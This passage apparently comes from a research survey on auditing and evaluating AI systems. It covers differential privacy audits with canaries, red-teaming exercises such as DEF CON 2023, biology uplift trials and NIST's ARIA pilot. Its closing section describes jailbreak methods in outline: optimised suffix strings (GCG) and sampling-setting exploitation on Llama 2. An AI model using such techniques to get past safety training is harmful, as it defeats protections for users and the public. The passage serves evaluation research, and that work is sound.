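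The inequality must hold whichever of the two collections contains the letter. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one letter can change a probability. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, an ε of 1 allows 2.7 and an ε of 8 allows almost 3,000.

The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a program that publishes one message chosen at random from 100,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, even though it exposes somebody every time it runs.

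The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, calculates how each one would change the model's parameters, and applies the combined change. DP-SGD shrinks any record's contribution that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total so that no single contribution stands out. The possible privacy loss summed over all the updates gives a proven ε and δ for the whole run.

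### How an attack can refute a privacy claim

The definition limits every membership inference attack. Let S be the set of models that would lead a particular attacker to say that the letter was in the training data. If the hospital trained on the letter, the probability of getting a model in S is the attacker's true positive rate (TPR). If it did not, the probability of getting a model in S is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives:

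TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet and to attackers with unlimited computing power. The table shows what the limit allows at a false positive rate of 0.1% when δ is too small to matter. The last column gives the largest share of guesses an attacker can expect to get right in the coin-toss game.

| ε | Highest true positive rate | Highest share of correct guesses |
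|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An auditor can also turn the inequality around to learn about ε from an attack:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a company sells the hospital a training program and claims that ε is 1. An auditor attacks the resulting models and achieves a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The ratio of these rates is 100, and ε must be at least the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is about 4.6. If the auditor measured the rates accurately, the claim is false, and either the proof or the program contains a mistake.

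If the attack had achieved a true positive rate of only 0.2%, the same calculation would have given a lower bound of about 0.7. That bound is consistent with the company's claim, but also with a true ε of 5 and a poor attack. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that a proof gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound. An audit contradicts a claim if its lower bound is above the claimed value, but a lower bound below that value does not confirm the claim.

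### Why confidence limits replace the raw rates

The calculation requires the actual true and false positive rates, but an auditor only has estimates. Because a lucky run of guesses can make a private procedure look leaky, auditors use the low end of a confidence interval for the true positive rate and the high end for the false positive rate.

In the following example, the auditor trains a model many times with the letter and the same number of times without it. The last column is calculated from 95% intervals, ignoring δ.

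| Training runs | Correct flags | False flags | ε from raw rates | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with, 100 without | 10 | 0 | Infinite | 0.3 |
| 1,000 with, 1,000 without | 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 with, 10,000 without | 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

In the first row, the raw rates suggest that the procedure provides no privacy, because the auditor happened to see no false flags. The cautious bound shows that the evidence is too weak to refute even a claim of ε = 1. In the second row, the bound is well below 4.6 but still refutes the claim of ε = 1.

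Steinke and colleagues generally use 95% confidence, which means that the audit will report a bound above the true ε at most one time in 20. They admit that they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, a common shortcut that raises the chance of reporting a bound above the true ε. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the number of guesses on one set of data and running the audit on another.

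### Planted records and audits from one training run

Training a large model thousands of times would cost far too much. Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit a procedure from a single run, using many records at once instead of one record many times. Their method relies on canaries, which are test records that the auditor plants in the training data. The hospital could do the following:

1. Write 1,000 messages from invented patients and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
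2. Fine-tune the chatbot once, on all the real messages and the chosen canaries.
3. Score each canary by how well the chatbot predicts it.
4. Guess that the 100 canaries with the highest scores were in the training data and the 100 with the lowest scores were not, and make no guess about the other 800.
5. Compare the guesses with the coins.

Before the auditor sees the model, the odds for each canary are even. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If ε is 1, the auditor should get at most about 146 of the 200 guesses right on average. If the auditor gets 180 right, the raw estimate of ε is ln(180/20), or 2.2, and the 95% confidence lower bound is about 1.8.

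The canaries go through the same training run and can affect one another, so the auditor cannot assume that the 200 guesses are independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the calculation is still valid. A large number of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), apart from a correction that depends on δ.

They tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 canaries. The proofs gave upper bounds on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the audit gave corresponding lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The results are consistent with the proofs, but the gap between the bounds can be wide. In the last case, an ε of 3.5 allows a factor of 33, while an ε of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000.

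Those results come from a white-box audit, in which the auditor sees the model after every update and can plant artificial contributions to the updates. A black-box auditor can only plant ordinary records and examine the finished model, and got much weaker results, especially when the training data also contained many other photographs. Steinke and colleagues suggest that the proofs may be too pessimistic about attackers who only see the finished model, or that the attacks may be poor. The audit's results don't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be good news for the hospital's patients. *UniAud* (2025) warns that black-box audits that use a single training run may understate the real risk.

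Part of the gap comes from the method itself. Steinke and colleagues simulated a simple procedure whose exact ε was 4.38 at the chosen δ, and their best lower bound was about 2.7. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) also notes that an auditor with one run has no reference models, so attacks such as LiRA are unsuitable.

### The most exposed records

An auditor who wants a high lower bound should attack the records that leak most. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show that an average over all records can greatly understate how much these records leak. They trained 20,000 models on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how well the LiRA attack worked on each photograph. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was about 4% across all photographs, but 99.9% for the most exposed one.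 Sampling error aside, the lower-bound formula gives an ε of at least 3.7 from the first figure and 6.9 from the second.

They also describe an imaginary procedure called "name and shame", which announces whether one particular person's record was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, yet an attack's average true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most one divided by the number of records. Adding more people to the data would make the average look better without helping the person named.

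The most exposed photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as one of a boat on land. In the hospital's data, the most exposed messages would probably be from patients with rare conditions or unusual combinations of medicines.

Training 20,000 models is rarely possible, so Aerni and colleagues looked for canaries that would stand in for the most exposed record. They used 500 canaries and 64 models. Using 500 random photographs would again have given a true positive rate of about 4%, and even the 500 most exposed gave only 63%, because few records are extremely exposed. Deliberately mislabelled photographs came close to the 99.9%. The canaries also have to differ from one another. If the hospital wrote 500 messages about the same rare disease, the chatbot would learn about the disease in general and would be less likely to memorise each message.

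Aerni and colleagues retested five defences that had no mathematical guarantee, using canaries and attacks suited to each one. They found that earlier tests had understated the leakage by a factor of about ten, so a small lower bound from one attack does not prove that other attacks will fail. DP-SGD leaked less than all five defences at similar accuracy, even though the researchers had reduced its noise so far that ε, its proven upper bound on leakage, was too large to be a meaningful guarantee. A large upper bound therefore does not prove that attacks will succeed.

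Some researchers think that audits of this kind set too strict a standard. Differential privacy protects every possible record against an attacker who may know or control all the others. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, argue that such an attacker is unrealistic where only trusted staff can add records, as in many hospitals. They propose a weaker guarantee for records drawn from the ordinary population, which needs less noise and so reduces accuracy less. Their objection is stronger against audits that plant artificial contributions than against the finding about the boat on land, since that photograph was already in an ordinary collection.

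### Mistakes in privacy software

A proof describes a procedure on paper, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected the promised guarantees.

One auditing tool examines the steps inside a program instead of attacking its finished results. It runs the program on one data set and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a data set that differs by one record, with the same random numbers, and forces those steps to repeat the recorded outputs. If the program still proceeds differently, private data has leaked into a part that should not depend on it. The tool also checks whether the inputs to the noisy steps differ by more than the program assumes, in which case the program adds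 too little noise. For software the auditors do not trust, a second version runs each noisy step many times and estimates its privacy loss.

Several of the mistakes were simple:

- SmartNoise SDK cleaned the data to limit extreme values, then used the original data in the calculation.
- Diffprivlib calculated how much noise a linear regression needed from only the lower limit of each variable, when it should have used the larger of the two limits.
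- Synthcity could set the amount of noise to zero.
- MOSTLY AI's software could use its privacy allowance twice and count it once.
- Opacus, a library for training models with DP-SGD, used the exact number of records in its calculations, although its guarantee treats that number as private. This matters mainly for small data sets.

The auditors found no violations in several other libraries, including OpenDP, JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. Cebere and colleagues explain that a flagged bug is a real error in the program, but a clean audit covers only the data sets and program paths that the auditors tried. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the 13 violations are not a full count.

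### VaultGemma

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report both a mathematical guarantee and an attack test for the language model of that name. Google trained the model, which has one billion parameters, with DP-SGD from the start. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker could achieve a true positive rate above about 0.74%.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), rather than a person or a document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy of a sequence separately. The standard calculation for a group of records multiplies ε by the size of the group, so seven copies of a sequence would have an ε of up to 14, which allows a factor of over a million.

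For the attack test, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about one million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorised text in VaultGemma, but detected some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

Without the guarantee, this result would be weak evidence about other attacks, such as prompts of a different length. Because the guarantee exists, the test can check for problems the proof leaves out, such as programming mistakes and repeated documents. The training program took its shrinking and noise steps from JAX Privacy, one of the libraries in which Cebere and colleagues found no violations. Neither test proves that the program was correct, but each could have revealed a serious mistake.

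The protection appears to have reduced VaultGemma's accuracy. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average factual accuracy was 43% on AI topics and 40% on science, compared with 52% and 50% for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole difference. But a hospital that chose a more private model could give patients more false medical information.

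VaultGemma's guarantee covers only the text that Google trained it on, so it would not protect the hospital's patients if the hospital fine-tuned the model on their messages in the ordinary way. The hospital would need to use differential privacy in its own fine-tuning and decide whether to protect single messages or all of a patient's messages.

### Why harmful answers have no such limit

Differential privacy can set an upper bound because researchers defined the harm mathematically, as the effect of one record on the probabilities of the models that training could produce. Adding noise during training can then limit that effect. No comparable theorem limits harmful outputs. Whether advice about a blood thinner is dangerous depends on the patient and what the patient already knows, and no known training method provably limits how often a chatbot will misjudge this.

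Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical research showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will make it do so. Safety training can make such prompts harder to find, but does not remove them.

The hospital's red team can therefore supply a lower bound but no upper bound. A high lower bound may be reason enough to keep the chatbot offline, but a low one is not enough to decide whether to release it, because the true rate for a capable attacker could be slightly higher or many times higher. Waiting for proof of safety would mean never releasing any chatbot, which also has a downside if patients then wait longer for answers.

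Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest a more practical aim, borrowed from computer security, of making a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. Microsoft worked towards this with its Phi-3 language models by repeatedly attacking them and fixing the problems its testers found. The hospital's testers could do the same and record how many hours each successful attack took. They would have to look outside the test to learn who would want to attack the chatbot and what an attacker would gain. They would also have to consider patients who receive dangerous advice without attacking the chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than an attacker obtaining the same advice on purpose.

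## The view that harm must be measured where systems are used

Some researchers think that organisations have to measure harm where people use a system, because harm depends on who receives an output, what they do with it and what they could have done without it. An attack test ends when the system answers. If a hospital's chatbot tells a tester to stop taking a blood thinner, the judge counts the attack as a success, although nobody has been harmed. A pharmacist reading the same answer would ignore it. A patient who lives alone might follow it, or might already have read the same advice on a website. Researchers often call this approach sociotechnical, because it treats people, organisations and software as parts of one system.

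### The 2023 DEF CON exercise

In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the public exercise at DEF CON to explain what red teaming can and cannot assess. More than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns attacking eight language models. The organisers set 21 challenges in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, to claim that some groups of people are worth less than others, or to pretend to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of the submissions as successful. Participants presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked, so the success rate per attempt was probably lower.

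The credit card challenge alone drew over 2,000 submissions, and in more than 1,000 of them a model revealed the card number. This was an indisputable failure, and Friedler and colleagues think red teaming works best on flaws of this kind. But the organisers had hidden the number for the exercise, so no cardholder lost money. To assess its own risk, a bank would also have to find out whether its chatbot has access to real card numbers and whether its fraud checks would stop a thief who obtained one.

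Red teaming works less well when people disagree about what counts as a failure. Friedler and colleagues give fairness as an example. A hospital's chatbot might give vaguer answers to patients who write in poor English, and a judge who read the answers one at a time might find nothing to flag. The fixed challenges at DEF CON also prevented participants from finding kinds of failure the organisers had not thought of, and some participants doubted that the DEF CON exercise was red teaming.

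Friedler and colleagues recommend combining red teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, rather than abandoning it. They also recommend that, before testing starts, organisations have the staff and money to fix problems.

### Testing the organisation as well as the model

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises follow the same steps: gather a group, give it access to a finished system, invite it to provoke bad behaviour and analyse the results. They think red teams should also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. They draw on studies of how routine practices contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

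Every morning, a nurse at the hospital might review the conversations that the chatbot has flagged as worrying. If there are 300 a day, the nurse will probably skim them. The hospital's 200 attack goals could not reveal this problem, because it has nothing to do with what the chatbot writes.

Singh and colleagues also object that public events let people judge systems that companies have already built but give them no say in systems still in development. Patients could have told the hospital at the planning stage that they mostly send messages at night, when no pharmacist is on duty.

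Majumdar and colleagues draw on similar criticisms to propose testing the model itself and, separately, the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The hospital's team, for example, might ask whether a telephone line would serve patients better. At the design stage, the team would look for ways people could come to rely on the system too much, such as a patient with chest pain typing a question to the chatbot instead of calling an ambulance.

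The evidence for this wider kind of red teaming comes from interviews, observation and experience in other fields. It shows that testing the model alone misses real causes of failure, but not how much harm this red teaming prevents.

### What membership reveals about a person

Harm from membership inference depends on how a person's record got into the training data, as well as on the attack, because this affects what an attacker learns about the person by correctly identifying the record as training data.

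Suppose an attacker wants to know whether someone has HIV. Let q be the attack's precision, m the share of people in the training data who have HIV, and u the share among people who are not in it. Then:

P(HIV | flag) = q × m + (1 − q) × u

The table gives invented figures for an attack that is equally precise on three models. In each case q is 90% and u is 1%.

| Training data | Share of people in it with HIV | Probability of HIV after a flag |
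|---|---|---|
| Messages to an HIV clinic | 100% | 90% |
| Messages to a general hospital | 2% | 1.9% |
| Pages from the public web | 1% | 1% |

A flag amounts to a diagnosis at the clinic, but at the general hospital it reveals that the person contacted the hospital and little about HIV. Developers of large language models collect pages from the public web, and a person's presence in such a collection usually reveals only that someone put text by or about them online. A model fine-tuned on a support forum for people with an addiction would be an exception, closer to the clinic's model.

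The harm also depends on what the attacker already knew. Someone who has a patient's letter can read the diagnosis in it, and may gain nothing new from learning that the chatbot was trained on the letter. The attack reveals more when the record the attacker holds does not contain the secret. A person's genome does not show which medical study they joined, so the DNA test by Homer and colleagues could reveal this to an attacker who already had the genome.

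Attackers also differ in what they do with the information. An abusive partner could use a flag to find out that someone had sought help, while an auditor who got the same flag would report a leak. A membership test on a model trained on web pages can still help the auditor, because it may show that single records influence the model too much. That result describes the training procedure, so the auditor needs other evidence to say whether anyone on those pages is worse off.

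### Uplift and its comparison group

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They object that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a web search. A model would therefore fail such an exercise for repeating the first page of search results, even though this adds almost nothing to an attacker's ability. The exercise could also miss a model that gives no forbidden answers but greatly increases a beginner's ability by correcting their mistakes for weeks.

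Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions:

- People work alone, with search engines and the other usual tools.
- The AI system works alone.
- People work with the AI system.

If H is the performance of people alone and HAI is the performance of people with AI, the uplift ratio is:

U = HAI / H

Suppose 10% of people complete a task with only the internet and 30% complete it when they also have a model. U is then 30/10, or 3. If the model completes the task 40% of the time by itself, people are getting less out of it than it could give. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this shortfall with a second ratio, HAI / max(H, AI), which here is 30/40, or 0.75.

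The result of an uplift study depends heavily on the comparison group. Almost any chatbot would show a large uplift if the comparison group had no tools, and a dangerous model might show none if that group had another dangerous model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word does not specify a study's design, its target quantity or the direction of the effect.

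The ratio also doesn't show the size of the absolute change. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a U of 4, but the first adds 3 successes per 100 attempts and the second adds 60. U is infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds and at least one person in the other group does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it could easily be due to chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a comparison group of ten has a 60% chance of containing nobody who succeeds.

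Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a U of 5, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect lies within a stated limit before calling a model safe.

### Uplift trials in 2025 and 2026

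Most published trials concern biology, where companies and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, attempting five tasks that together model a virology procedure. The researchers gave 77 participants access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous answers.

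The trial's main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, but the interval's upper limit is well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example.

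Other results suggested that the models might have helped. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers included people who dropped out. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group completed the step. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with the models, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

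Written tests would have suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A common explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires practical skill that text cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice. This weakens the trial as evidence that researchers must observe people, because a test of outputs could have found the same errors if its designers had known what beginners would ask. However, it took a trial with beginners to learn what they would ask.

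Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result for work done on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They randomly assigned 47 novices to use either language models or the internet only, and the other ten alternated between the two. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet only (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

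A third trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared two models and had no internet-only group. Ten people used an early version of Beam, a new model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing competing model. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure, with help only from their assigned model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

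| Trial | What people did | People | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 153 | Internet only | 5.2% completed with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems on a computer | 57 | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A written plan | 20 | A rival model | Median score of zero in both groups |

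Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores are mildly reassuring, but the trial could not measure uplift relative to using the internet alone, because no participants did that. It was designed to test whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from a model that people could already use. That comparison is reasonable for one release, but if every developer compared its model with the latest rival, the danger could grow a little with each release without any trial reporting a significant increase.

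Earlier trials were mostly small as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and another laboratory's pilot with ten people, whose results favoured the AI group but were inconclusive because the sample was so small. It also lists a trial that found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its choice of a stricter safety level for Claude Opus 4.

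Uplift is a closer measure of harm than an attack success rate, but uplift and harm can still differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the 153-person trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. Harm could plausibly rise less than ability, because few people want to start an outbreak and those who do face other obstacles.

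### NIST's ARIA pilot

In 2024 NIST launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which runs attack tests alongside tests with ordinary users. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) lists among its aims closing the gaps that make it hard to generalise from test results to the real world. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three scenarios:

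- TV Spoilers: discuss a television series without giving away the plot.
- Meal Planner: suggest meals that fit the user's diet and preferences.
- Pathfinder: give accurate travel information.

The scenarios are harmless substitutes for more serious risks. According to the testers' instructions, printed in the full report by NIST (2025), spoilers stand for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Meals stand for risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias, and travel stands for false statements that a model makes confidently.

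NIST tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used three fixed prompts for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In red teaming, people tried to break an application's guardrails, the rules about what it should and should not tell a user. Field testing means observing a system while ordinary people use it in realistic conditions. The field testers chose a series, a meal or a trip that interested them and chatted until they had what they needed. An application violated its guardrails if it withheld permitted information or released prohibited information, so it could not score well by refusing everything.

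Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to risk scores from 0 to 10 and combined them in a measurement tree, in which each score is calculated from the more detailed ones below it. For example, application A's red-teaming score of 2.88 is the average of 3.52 from the annotators and 2.24 from the red teamers. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

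| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Pathfinder) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B (TV Spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C (Meal Planner) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Application C is not necessarily riskier than application A. NIST warns that such comparisons are not meaningful, because the applications and their tasks differ. Application C might have scored well on travel, and application A badly on meals. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) add in *Branching Out* that they did not rank the applications because the pilot did not account for measurement uncertainty.

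Red teaming gave the highest score for application A, field testing for B and model testing for C. An organisation that had used only one kind of test would have missed the highest score for two of the three applications. This supports the case for field testing, but the scores are not directly comparable, because model testing had no human user to fill in a questionnaire and its scores come from annotators alone. If we compare only the annotators' scores, red teaming gives the highest result for B as well as A, with 3.75 for B against 3.58 for field testing.

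Application B's high field-testing score came from its users. Their median answers on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction were all 5.00, which appears to be the middle of the seven-point scale. Their median answer on whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers gave the lowest possible risk score, 0. The users seem to have found the chatbot mediocre, which matters for the "validity and reliability" NIST was scoring but is not the same as harm.

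Application C's model-testing score has a different weakness. The annotators' ratings included a 9.00 for problems with basic functions and a 7.00 for poor responses, but Greenberg and colleagues note that these high scores came from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the fixed prompts may not resemble real requests. For example, few people planning a meal would ask for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", as one of the prompts did.

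Taking the highest of three scores also tends to overstate risk when the scores are uncertain. If the true score were 3 on every test and each estimate had a standard error of 1, the highest estimate would average about 3.8.

### Disagreement in the pilot

NIST's annotators were often unsure whether an application had violated a guardrail in the dialogues they assessed. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15% of the answers), for tasks as simple as not revealing a television plot. Deciding whether advice about a blood thinner is dangerous would be harder.

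NIST lists a second set of answers, which it calls calibrated, with 49 yes and 218 no. Yes answers make up 18% of this set, compared with 29% of the definite answers in the first. The difference could be due to different dialogues or a different standard. The totals do not pair answers about the same dialogue, so they do not show how often two annotators disagreed. According to NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, the annotation method is meant to account for assessors' subjectivity.

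In field testing, annotators and users also scored the same applications differently. Annotators gave application A a higher risk score than users did (3.06 against 1.67), but gave application B a lower one (3.58 against 5.00). For guardrail violations by application B, the annotators' score was 3.26 and the users' was 0. Asking users about their experience is a poor way to find harms they may not recognise, such as a spoiler for a series they have not seen or a wrong dose of medicine.

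The pilot was also very small. Greenberg and colleagues report that the scores drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. If a serious failure happened in one session out of 100, then 19 sessions would miss it 83% of the time. NIST asked field testers how likely they were to cook the meal, watch the show or take the trip. Those answers came closest to measuring what people would do with an output, but they are not part of the published risk scores, and the pilot did not check what testers did afterward. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes the test environment as a simulation of the contexts in which people use AI.

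ARIA is not a certification programme (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*), so an organisation cannot use a low score as a mark of approval. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of this kind of evaluation. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, proposes field testing and red teaming where organisations deploy a system. For the hospital, that would mean observing patients and staff on its own wards.

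### Objections to relying on field evidence

People who use attacks to estimate risk object that field evidence comes late. The 153-person trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models gave more accurate advice on the same work, so the trial's modest estimate may not apply to those models. Evidence from real use comes even later, because people must first have the system, and by then some may already have been harmed.

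Vaccaro and colleagues accept this problem. They suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift varies with a model's scores on standard written tests, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction crossed a set limit. This would make human trials and output tests depend on each other. The method would also need many comparable trials, but existing trials differ in their tasks, participants and comparison groups.

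Field tests, like small attack tests, miss rare events. Jones and colleagues' method can forecast such failures from the probabilities of harmful answers, which a person watching patients never sees.

Researchers cannot ethically gather direct evidence of the worst harms. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon or let patients follow deadly advice, so they use safer substitutes, such as television spoilers in place of dangerous secrets. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones, and suggest that it should explain more than 25% of the variation. A substitute could meet that standard and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would also still have to assume that performance on the safe tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one.

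Security researchers also object that an average over ordinary people is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. In the 153-person trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and none of the participants was trying to hurt anyone. Some decisions also don't require field evidence. Microsoft did not need a trial to decide that it should update the outdated video software its red team had found. Field evidence can also miss a harm, since watching patients would not reveal that someone was secretly identifying them from the chatbot.

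Few sociotechnical researchers would dispute that attacks are useful before a launch. The hospital could fix the weaknesses its red team found, then open the chatbot to two wards and have a pharmacist check every answer before a patient saw it. The staff would learn what patients really ask and how often the chatbot answers wrongly, but not how often patients follow wrong advice, because the pharmacist would have stopped it from reaching them.

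## When attack success rates can be compared

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two companies' chatbots. One company reports an attack success rate of 15% and the other 30%. People who use attack results to estimate risk would call the first chatbot safer if both companies had tested well and in the same way. Security researchers would object that both figures are lower bounds, so a better attacker might reverse the order. Chouldechova and colleagues identified the conditions that must hold before anyone can draw a conclusion from two such rates, and found that many published comparisons do not meet them.

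### Two conditions

Suppose one attack method meets 65% of the goals in a test and another meets 40%. These rates only estimate the quantities the test is meant to measure. Anyone who calls the first method better is comparing those quantities and assuming that they capture what makes a method better.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to justify comparing two attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two target quantities are comparable. Measurement validity means that each rate validly measures its own target quantity.

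Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More people survive two years than three, so the new drug could look better even if it did nothing, and recruiting more patients would not help. No medical journal would accept such a trial, but the researchers found similar comparisons in well-known work on jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safety training.

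### How repeated attempts change the rate

Testers may make many attempts at each goal. A team that counts a goal as met when any attempt works will report a higher rate than a team that counts only one attempt.

Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. The first, GCG, adds a string of characters to the end of a harmful request and improves the string over 500 steps. The researchers then took one response using the final string. The second, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The researchers took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge assessed that one. The success rate was 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

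As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the first figure is the best of 392 responses and the second is the result of one. If the responses are independent and each has the same probability p of being harmful, the formula for the chance of at least one failure becomes, for k responses:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
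| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful response would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and almost never for a method that gets only one response. Generation Exploitation may still be the better jailbreak, but we can't tell from these figures. A fairer test would count the best result from 392 of the strings that GCG tried while searching for its final one.

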